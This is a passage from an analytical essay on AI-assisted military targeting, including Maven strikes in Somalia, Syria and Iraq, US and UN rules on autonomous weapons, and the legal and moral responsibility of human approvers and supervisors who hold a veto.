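A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time. Shabibi acknowledges this, and writes that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. A stronger study would compare Maven-assisted strikes with other strikes made under the same rules in the same months, but the number of Maven-assisted strikes is classified. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules loosened at about the same time but Maven arrived much later.

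Airwars claims, more cautiously, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, which matters because advocates often promise those benefits. But the figures don't show that AI made targeting worse, because strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more civilians without Maven. The counts also omit how many strikes hit their intended targets, so they can't measure accuracy directly.

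Manson's book suggests a reason to doubt the early software. Maven's first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. Detecting objects also differs from choosing whom to kill. Software that misses seven vehicles in ten is poor at reconnaissance, but it will not propose the vehicles it misses as targets. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which suggests that the military accepted more risk there while it learned to use the software.

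As far as anyone has reported, people approved the strikes in Somalia, and AI's role was to detect objects in video. Accountability was poor with or without AI. On 1 April 2018, four months into the later period, an American strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. They had accepted a ride to visit relatives. Nobody was held accountable, according to an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023). It is not known whether Maven's detections contributed to the strike.

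### Missing records of AI use

In two other cases, reporters connected Maven to a particular attack. Survivors or the military itself said that both attacks killed civilians. Both cases show how hard it is to determine afterwards what the software contributed.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. According to Manson, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been on his way home in that vehicle with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review that it opened after NPR investigated.

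If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander's error was to judge the people in it a threat. A detection can still influence such a judgement, since nobody would have attacked a vehicle that nobody had seen. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, seven years after the strike, so NPR's reporters had examined the strike without knowing to ask what the software had shown the commander.

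In the second case, the United States attacked 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024, after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile destroyed a car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing next to it. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the night's targets. In 2025 the US military confirmed al-Rawi's death and sent his family a two-line letter of condolence. The family says it has received no compensation.

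Reporters then asked whether AI had assisted the strike that killed him. According to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Central Command added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm.

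Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, took the reply to mean that the military does not keep the records needed to trace a target back to its sources. Her reading is reasonable, but a less damaging one is that the records exist and the office that answered could not match them to a remark in an interview. Either way, the military assured the public that the process had been free of errors while saying that it could not tell whether AI had been part of it. An investigator who doesn't know whether a program flagged the car can hardly judge whether an analyst relied too much on the program.

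Secrecy and missing records are different problems, though outsiders can't always tell them apart. The number of Maven-assisted strikes is classified, so somebody may have counted them. The Minab investigators could trace one site from its old label through Maven to the first day's list. This suggests the military can reconstruct at least the outline of a target's history when a senior commander orders an investigation, although the findings may stay secret.

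Recording only that a strike "used AI" would no longer help much. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme across the armed forces, and if every target passes through it, every strike will have the same note. A useful record would list what the software recommended and how it ranked the options, which data it used and how old they were, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and whether anyone objected. If the military kept such a record for every target, including those that people refused, it could estimate r and d from its own wars instead of from students and cadets. For Minab, the most important entries would have been the age of the label and the analyst's remarks from 2019.

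## Who is legally answerable under each form of control

Good records would show who made which mistake, but the law determines whether that person has to answer for it. No treaty in force requires a human in the loop, or even on the loop, and neither does the main American policy, although officials sometimes speak as if it did. The older rules that do apply place duties on the people who plan, decide on or could call off an attack, and switching from human approval to human veto changes who has those duties.

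### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, classifies weapons by who selects the target once someone has activated the weapon.

| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks individual targets or a specific group of them | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, though an operator can intervene and terminate engagements | Needed, except mainly for defending bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles |
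| Autonomous without such supervision | The weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming |

In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The exemption for supervised defences covers defence against saturation attacks, where the case for veto control is strongest. A force that wanted to use veto control for bombing trucks would need the officials' permission, which they could grant because the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon outright.

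Designers of all these weapons must let users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this wording had not changed since 2012 and was central to the American position at the United Nations. A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new directive had failed to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

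The phrase does not require a human in the loop. A commander who chooses an area, a time and a type of target, then lets the weapon find the targets, has exercised a kind of judgement. Yet a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and it defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon in the first place, which is true but applies equally to landmines.

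American policy does use the phrase "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2024 White House framework that forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives this as one example of how common the phrase has become. He argues that the Pentagon should stop using it to evaluate AI.

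The directive requires screens to show clearly which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot officer who didn't know that readying a launcher would fire it needed that information, and so did the airline pilots who approved more than they realised.

#### Does it cover software that only recommends?

The directive probably does not cover software that recommends attacks unless the software is part of a weapon. It excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On a plain reading, that leaves out a program like Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons.

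The directive arguably does cover decision support systems, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes jobs they do, such as pointing out potential targets to an operator and prioritizing selected targets. The Pentagon's dictionary also counts "related equipment" as part of a weapon system, which might include the program that supplies the targets. CSIS argued for treating such software as a weapon system, but as a proposal rather than a reading of the current rules. DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap for AI in target development. The directive covers a ranking program inside a missile launcher but probably not the same program at headquarters, even though its mistakes there could kill the same people.

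The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which apply to such software, require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. They also call for auditable methods and data sources. Central Command's reply that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted a strike is hard to reconcile with this. But the principles do not specify who must check a recommendation, or for how long.

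Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 directive was still in effect. Congress has added reporting requirements rather than limits on use. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act for 2026 also requires it to notify Congress when it waives a senior review. None of these provisions requires a person to approve a strike. Congress will also learn little from them about a program that only recommends targets, because they concern autonomous weapons.

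### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* quotes the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which is, in short, a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those steps.

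That description probably covers control by veto, because the system can complete an attack without anyone stepping in. It leaves out weapons that wait for an officer to approve each target and software that only makes recommendations. The rules on human control that the negotiators are writing would therefore not cover the kind of software used in Gaza and Iran.

The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It adds that states and individuals remain responsible at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, told the March 2026 session that automation bias threatens meaningful human control. The draft's clause on automation bias is welcome but weak. An army could satisfy it with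 a training video, because the draft sets no test for whether the measures work.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three further versions of the text between June and early September 2026. By August the draft had a paragraph requiring human judgement and control, with four specific measures. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, backed that paragraph in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states to keep its level of detail. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control", and to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias.

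The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Its members still disagreed about the effect of the wording. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye declared at the closing session that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control of a weapon.

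The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the plan. Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Existing law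 will probably have to determine who is liable until at least 2028.

### A limit set by contract

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language models for fully autonomous weapons. By May the two were in a legal battle, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic".

A supplier's conditions can restrain an army where the law does not, but only while the army needs that supplier. The Pentagon can turn to a company with fewer conditions, and the relatives of someone killed in a strike would generally have no right to enforce the contract. Anthropic's refusal also did not cover control by approval, under which Claude reportedly helped flag targets in Iran.

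### The rules for a wrong strike

Two treaties contain most of the relevant rules. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs how states conduct attacks in wars with each other. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and not launch an attack if they should expect excessive civilian harm |
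| Protocol I, Article 57(2)(b) | Nobody by name; in practice, anyone able to stop the attack | They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that civilian harm would be excessive |
| Protocol I, Article 91 | The state | It answers for everything its armed forces do, and owes compensation for violations if the case demands it |
| Rome Statute, Article 30 | Anyone accused of a crime under the statute | The prosecution must prove intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard |
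| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Military commanders | They are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes, failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them, and the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly |

The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, but it does not accept every detail of Article 57. The UN fact-finding mission's criticism of the Minab strike concerned the same duty to verify the target.

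In the example of the officer and the trucks, suppose that "launching soon" referred to a food programme. The trucks carried flour, Christo and the other three men in the yard were aid workers, and the missile killed all four. Suppose also that the army's country has joined both treaties and that nobody in the army wanted to kill civilians.

### The strike under approval

By pressing "approve", the officer decided upon the attack. Article 57 therefore required the officer to do everything feasible to verify that the trucks and the men were military targets. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A Patriot crew with a minute to save itself can verify very little. In this case, the convoy was about to leave, but the drone could have followed it while somebody found a translator. A court could reasonably conclude that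 more checking was feasible and that the officer breached Article 57.

The officer would reply that the software was usually right. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. The treaties give no error rate at which reliance becomes unreasonable. Article 50 of the Protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but Britain, for example, applies this only when substantial doubt remains after a proper assessment. If one in ten people with a rating of seven is a civilian, an officer who knows this has some doubt about each of them, but no treaty settles whether that is enough doubt to require holding fire.

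A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. Under Article 30, the officer must have meant to fire, which is easy to prove, and must also have known that the men were civilians or that the attack would hit civilians in the ordinary course of events. The International Criminal Court has read "in the ordinary course of events" as requiring virtual certainty, so being aware of a risk is not enough. The officer believed the software and thought the men were fighters. Article 32 allows a mistake of fact as a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge, as this one does.

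Relying on the machine can therefore protect an approver from a war crimes conviction, especially if the recommendation was convincing. Prosecutors may find it easier to convict an officer who opened the file, saw the word "flour" and fired anyway than one who never looked. A court can infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoided the truth, but spending twenty seconds per target under orders looks more like haste. Some other courts have been stricter. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, which could cover an officer who knew that the ratings were often wrong and did not care.

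A case without AI illustrates the distinction. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people through administrative measures and prosecuted nobody. Discipline after the air defence accidents was similarly light.

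National military law can punish conduct that the Rome Statute does not cover. American military courts, for instance, can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for negligence alone. The officer who approved the strike without looking at the evidence could face that charge if the orders required a proper check. If they required only a check that the target was a man, as an Israeli officer described, the approving officer might not have breached them.

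That leaves the commander, who decided that everyone rated seven or higher counted as a member of the enemy force and that three minutes was enough to confirm a rating. Command responsibility under Article 28 applies only to crimes committed by the commander's forces, though it covers a commander who merely "should have known" about them. If the officer was honestly mistaken, there was no crime, so the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. The software cannot replace the officer as the perpetrator, because it cannot commit a crime either.

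The commander still had duties under Article 57 as one of the people who planned the attack. Setting the threshold without finding out how often civilians were mislabelled at that level could breach those duties. To convict the commander of a crime, however, prosecutors would need to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge.

### The same strike under veto

In a variation of this case, the commander has told the system to attack trucks that leave the community centre between eight and ten in the evening. The system shows the officer each target with a thirty-second countdown and fires unless the officer presses "stop". The officer is watching another truck when the countdown ends, and the same four men die.

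The commander now looks much more like the person who decided on the attack. The duty to verify the target falls mainly on the commander, who had to fulfil it before any particular truck appeared. That is possible only if nearly everything that fits the target description is military. "Ballistic missiles heading for the base" may be narrow enough, but "trucks leaving the centre" is not, because a truck becomes a military target only through what it carries or does.

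The Red Cross has proposed restricting autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, which deals with this problem. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to normal service before the strike. The restriction would have prohibited the commander's order. Earlier drafts of the UN text included it, but the negotiators removed it.

It is less clear whether the officer decided anything. An officer who watches the countdown, agrees with the target and doesn't stop the attack has arguably decided to let it happen. That argument doesn't fit an officer who never saw the countdown, whose main duty is probably the one to cancel or suspend the attack. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets that duty as applying above all to the people who carry out attacks.

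The duty to cancel an attack is narrower than the duty to verify its target. An approver must seek out the facts beforehand, while a supervisor with a veto must cancel the attack only when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The officer was looking elsewhere, so nothing became apparent. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so the officer could not stop paying attention altogether. But that obligation is general, and it is harder to say what it required in those thirty seconds than what an approver should have checked.

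#### Failing to press the button

Suppose instead that the officer sees sacks of flour with twenty seconds left to veto the attack, realizes that the men are civilians and does nothing. Prosecutors would have to base their case on the officer's failure to act. If the attack had required approval, an officer with the same knowledge would have had to press a button to kill the men, and prosecutors would have a straightforward case of intentionally directing an attack against civilians.

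The Rome Statute has no general provision on omissions, because its drafters considered one and left it out. Prosecutors could argue that the officer took part in directing the attack by knowingly letting it proceed, or that the officer helped the commander's attack. Other international tribunals have convicted people for failing to act when they had a legal duty and the power to act. Protocol I itself, in Article 86, obliges states to suppress breaches that result from such failures. The officer's duty to cancel the attack could therefore support a conviction, but the prosecution would have several more things to prove:

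- that the officer had a legal duty to stop this attack
- that the stop button worked and there was still time to use it
- that pressing it would have saved the men
- that the officer understood the situation and chose not to act

Proving what an officer decided is especially difficult under veto. Under approval, the system can log a named person's decision and the second it was made, but under veto the log shows only that nobody pressed "stop". The officer might have agreed with the strike, frozen, looked away or thought the button was for something else. Investigators would need a record of what the screen showed, and perhaps of whether the officer had opened the alert.

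The form of control makes less difference to the distracted officer's criminal liability. Neither an honest approver nor a distracted supervisor has the knowledge that the war crime requires. National law might punish both for negligence, but it would judge the approver against an instruction to check each target and the supervisor against an instruction to keep watch. A supervisor with six countdowns running at once would have a good defence under either instruction.

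#### The commander who knew the odds

Veto control also creates a stronger case against the commander. Suppose the commander knows that one in twenty of the trucks that fit the description is civilian. Any one truck has only a 5% chance of being civilian, far from virtual certainty. But if the order stays in force until the system has destroyed a hundred trucks, the chance that at least one was civilian is 99.4%, assuming the errors are independent. The commander therefore knows that the order will kill civilians in the ordinary course of events.

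Lawyers could dispute whether that amounts to intent. A prosecutor would argue that the commander chose a description that was bound to include civilians. The defence would answer that the commander was attacking enemy trucks, that anyone who runs a long campaign knows some attacks will go wrong, and that if this knowledge alone proved intent, every general would be a war criminal. Courts have sometimes inferred an intention to attack civilians from how indiscriminate an attack was, so the outcome would probably depend on how broad the description was and whether a narrower one was available. If one in twenty of the trucks attacked were civilian, that might not be enough to infer intent, but ten in twenty very likely would be.

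The commander's position also changes after the first mistake. If the army learns on Tuesday that the system destroyed a food truck and uses the same settings on Wednesday, the commander can no longer claim ignorance of the fault. The same applies under approval to a commander who keeps the threshold at seven after discovering how many aid workers it flags. An army that never investigates its strikes keeps everyone ignorant of such faults, although the Protocol's duty to take precautions arguably requires it to learn from known errors.

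### The company and the state

The software's developers are unlikely to face criminal charges under either form of control. They do not normally plan or decide on attacks. To convict them of assisting a crime under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors would generally have to show that they acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas a company that sells a faulty classifier intends it to work.

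A civil claim has an easier standard of fault but faces other obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over designs the government had approved, as long as the contractors had warned the government of dangers they knew about. Four years later, in *Koohi v. United States*, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the government and companies involved in building Aegis. The court held that American law did not allow such claims over combat.

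In a country that did allow them, the form of control could matter. Under approval, the company would blame the officer who accepted the recommendation. Under veto, the company's software selected the truck and fired, so it would be harder to argue that the officer's silence was the real cause. The company could still blame the commander's description, or a contract that made the army responsible for the data, much as Palantir did after the Minab strike.

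In principle, the state has the fewest ways to escape responsibility. It answers for what the officer and the commander did or failed to do, and nobody has to prove that either meant to kill civilians. In both versions, the state has breached Article 57 if the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target. It has a defence if the mistake was reasonable. A strike can kill four aid workers without breaching the law if the people responsible took every feasible precaution and the evidence was still misleading.

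Even when a state is responsible, compensation can be hard to obtain. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state is usually immune in other countries' courts from claims over its armed forces' conduct. Iran pursued a case over Flight 655 for seven years before the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Aegis's form of control did not affect the outcome.

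### Is existing law enough?

Defenders of the current rules can point out that somebody had a duty to verify the target in both versions of the strike. These duties are not tied to any particular technology, so an army cannot avoid them by buying new software. The Pentagon broadly agrees. Its official told Lyngaas that operators and their commanders, not the software, must answer for whether the military uses AI lawfully. Türkiye's declaration in Geneva is consistent with this view. Corn thinks the Pentagon is moving too fast, but he also notes that both AI and people are only as good as the data they have.

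A duty to do what is feasible requires less when there is less time, and an army that plans its own attacks chooses how much time to allow. An officer given twenty seconds can say that a proper check was not feasible. Investigators should then examine whoever set that limit, but they often begin with the last person to touch the controls, and the planning records may be secret or missing. If nobody had the knowledge required for a war crime, nobody is guilty of one, which is one reason some writers speak of a responsibility gap.

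Defenders also reply that nobody went to prison for Kunduz, and no AI was to blame for it. They argue that the law deliberately spares soldiers who make honest mistakes, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not change that. This is a convincing argument against more prosecutions, but a much less convincing one against rules on checking and record-keeping. The state's own responsibility depends on what was feasible and what its officers did, and outsiders can seldom prove either. Requiring armies to log each recommendation and its review would make the existing duties easier to enforce, while still leaving honest mistakes unpunished.

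### Does approval only look lawful?

Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that judging whether someone is a lawful target depends on context, such as what the person is doing at that moment. She says a program that turns phone records and images into a finished target profile removes that context, so the operator authorises an attack without the knowledge needed to judge it. In her view, having a human in the loop then gives the public an illusion of due care. She accepts software that only displays information, because people can still draw their own conclusions from it.

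The experiments support part of this. People did worse when a machine gave them a wrong recommendation than when it gave them only facts. An officer who checks only the target's sex is also not assessing anything legally relevant. But Villar goes too far in concluding that due care is unfeasible with such systems. A program can show the calls and trips behind a rating, and an officer can have the time and the means to question them. Some targets can also be judged with much less context than Christo could, since an officer shown a tank firing its gun does not need to know much about the driver.

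Her argument also leaves out that approval gives a particular person a legal duty to verify each target shortly before the attack, when the newest information is available. Under veto, most of that duty moves to a commander who acted hours earlier. Under Article 57, an approver who lacks enough information to judge a target must find out more, if feasible, and must refuse if real doubt remains. An army that expects its officers to approve targets they cannot judge is therefore breaking the law, and an investigator can show this if the orders and records survive.

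DiNapoli objects to the terms themselves, because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on where one draws the loop. In his example, the driver of a car with adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. He adds that the wording sets no standard for how good the person's involvement must be and draws attention away from earlier decisions. He would replace it with meaningful human control, exercised at several stages of a system's development and use. He thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed way.

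He is right that a person's place in the loop does not show how good their review was. The distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control is still useful for assigning liability, though, when it is applied to a single attack by asking what happens if the officer does nothing. The answer affects which duty the officer had and whether a prosecutor must prove an act or an omission. The term "meaningful" has problems too. States have argued for years over whether control should be meaningful, sufficient or appropriate, and UNODA's programme for the September talks included a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Even if states agreed on a word, a court would still have to decide whether three minutes with a mistranslated message was enough.

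## Arguments and experiments on moral responsibility and blame

Even when a strike kills four aid workers without anyone having committed a crime, their families may want to know whose fault it was. Some philosophers argue that certain machines create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but it would be unfair to blame any person for it. If they are right, the choice between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto also matters because one of them might close the gap.

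### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. In his view, it follows that whoever lit a candle is at fault if it burns down a house in normal use, while the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

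Machines that learn seem to be an exception to this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Engineers also cannot simply read what a neural network has learned, because it is stored as numerical weights. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make some errors to improve.

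The argument has three steps:

- Responsibility for a harm requires control over it and knowledge of the relevant facts.
- Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or enough knowledge of what it will do.
- Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the buyer about such attacks, or if the machine had since learned to make choices they could not foresee. It would also be unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chose the target itself. Blaming the machine would be pointless, he thinks, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their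 commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow's argument, unlike Matthias's, depends on the moral claim that an army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. He thinks an army owes at least this much to its enemies and their grieving relatives. He accepts that war will always include some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

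### What approval and veto restore

Both writers considered having a person check the machine. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because nobody would need the software if an expert were available. That argument does not apply to a command post, which has officers and uses software to help them get through more targets. But Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them, and both problems arise there.

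Sparrow thinks that human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He expects armies to abandon it eventually, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link to the person who approves. He also thinks a version of the problem arises even when people make the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses icons to show which objects are probably hostile. He asks whether the pilot is responsible for what follows if an icon is wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced almost exactly this situation.

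Approval therefore restores control over whether the attack happens, because the officer has to act and is free to refuse. A veto restores control only if the supervisor notices the attack in time. Neither supplies the knowledge that Matthias's rule also requires. An approver who sees only a rating has control without knowledge, while a supervisor who understands the situation and has a minute to intervene may have both.

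Critics have attacked each step of the argument. The claim that nobody can control or foresee what a learning machine does is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. An army can stop its software from learning after the final tests and then measure how often it goes wrong. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not tell anyone what a particular lift will do. This is true, but blame does not require foreseeing the particular case. A driver who speeds past a school cannot foresee which child will step into the road, but is still at fault for taking the risk. Similarly, an officer who knows that one rating in ten is wrong can be at fault for approving strikes without checking.

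Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons. A commander who orders artillery fire knows that shells may land off target and answers for those that do. His argument requires a machine that makes its own decisions in some stronger sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, replies that arguments of this kind rest on an incoherent idea. The objection can be put as a dilemma. If the machine really makes decisions, it is hard to see why it should not answer for them, and otherwise the decisions belong to the people who built it and sent it out. Sparrow offers child soldiers as a middle case, but a program that sorts phone records and ranks trucks is very different from a child.

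Other critics deny that responsibility always requires control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This gives victims' relatives someone to hold to account, and a general who had signed such a promise would have good reason to restrict the machine's use. The commander's consent also weakens Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander is unfair. But a promise to take the blame does not show that the person was at fault. An army could also get someone too junior to refuse to sign, which is presumably why the proposal requires high standing.

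### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for human control, meant to prevent a responsibility gap. They apply these conditions to the whole system of people, software and weapon. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

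The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the commander would not attack a building with children inside, the system must not let such an attack go ahead. A good result is not enough if the system would have acted wrongly had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A targeting program that identifies fighters by their phone habits might likewise do well but mistake an aid worker who makes many calls for a fighter.

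The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that people may justifiably blame him or her for those effects. This person need not be present at the attack. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time can still be responsible for the crash, because he chose to drink before driving. Responsibility for a machine's action can similarly go back to an earlier decision, including one that somebody else made.

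A responsibility gap can still open when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No individual has all of the required understanding. The published account of the Minab strike is somewhat similar. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, while Palantir says that finding faults in the data was not its job.

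Designers and users also have duties before anything goes wrong. Users should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check reasonably easy. If an officer discovers on the first day that the screen hides the evidence behind a rating, he should object before the first strike. If he keeps quiet for a month, he becomes partly responsible for his own ignorance.

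### A hurried approver and a well-informed supervisor

One hypothetical officer must approve every strike, but he has twenty seconds for each and sees only a name, a photograph and a rating. A second officer can veto fire from guns that shoot down drones near a base. She knows from tests that the software sometimes mistakes light aircraft for drones. She deals with one object at a time, and has a minute and a separate camera to check it.

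Suppose that he catches 5% of wrong recommendations, such as a strike on a civilian, and she catches 90%, such as firing on a light aircraft mistaken for a drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliable a system must be to satisfy the tracking condition, but 5% could hardly be enough. A strike would also not happen if he had no time to get to the recommendation, but that would not count as tracking, because he would block sound and wrong attacks alike.

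The human in the loop also fails the tracing condition, because he does not know how the program arrives at its ratings or how often they are wrong. He knows only that people will blame him. The human on the loop understands both the system and her own position, so a human on the loop can meet conditions that a human in the loop fails.

The operator with a veto passes the test, but this doesn't support veto control, because she has more time, better information and an easier task than the operator who must approve each attack. He would also pass with those advantages. If she looks away, only the software can still distinguish an aircraft from a drone.

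His failure also does not settle whether the system he works in meets the conditions. His commander may know exactly how often the ratings are wrong and accept that people will hold her responsible, which would satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even say that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. She is then clearly to blame. That is a sensible verdict on her, but it means that the same twenty-second approvals pass or fail depending on whose reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about that.

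### The moral crumple zone

A person who approves an AI-recommended attack in a hurry may be blamed whether or not he deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

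One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators judged it by a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

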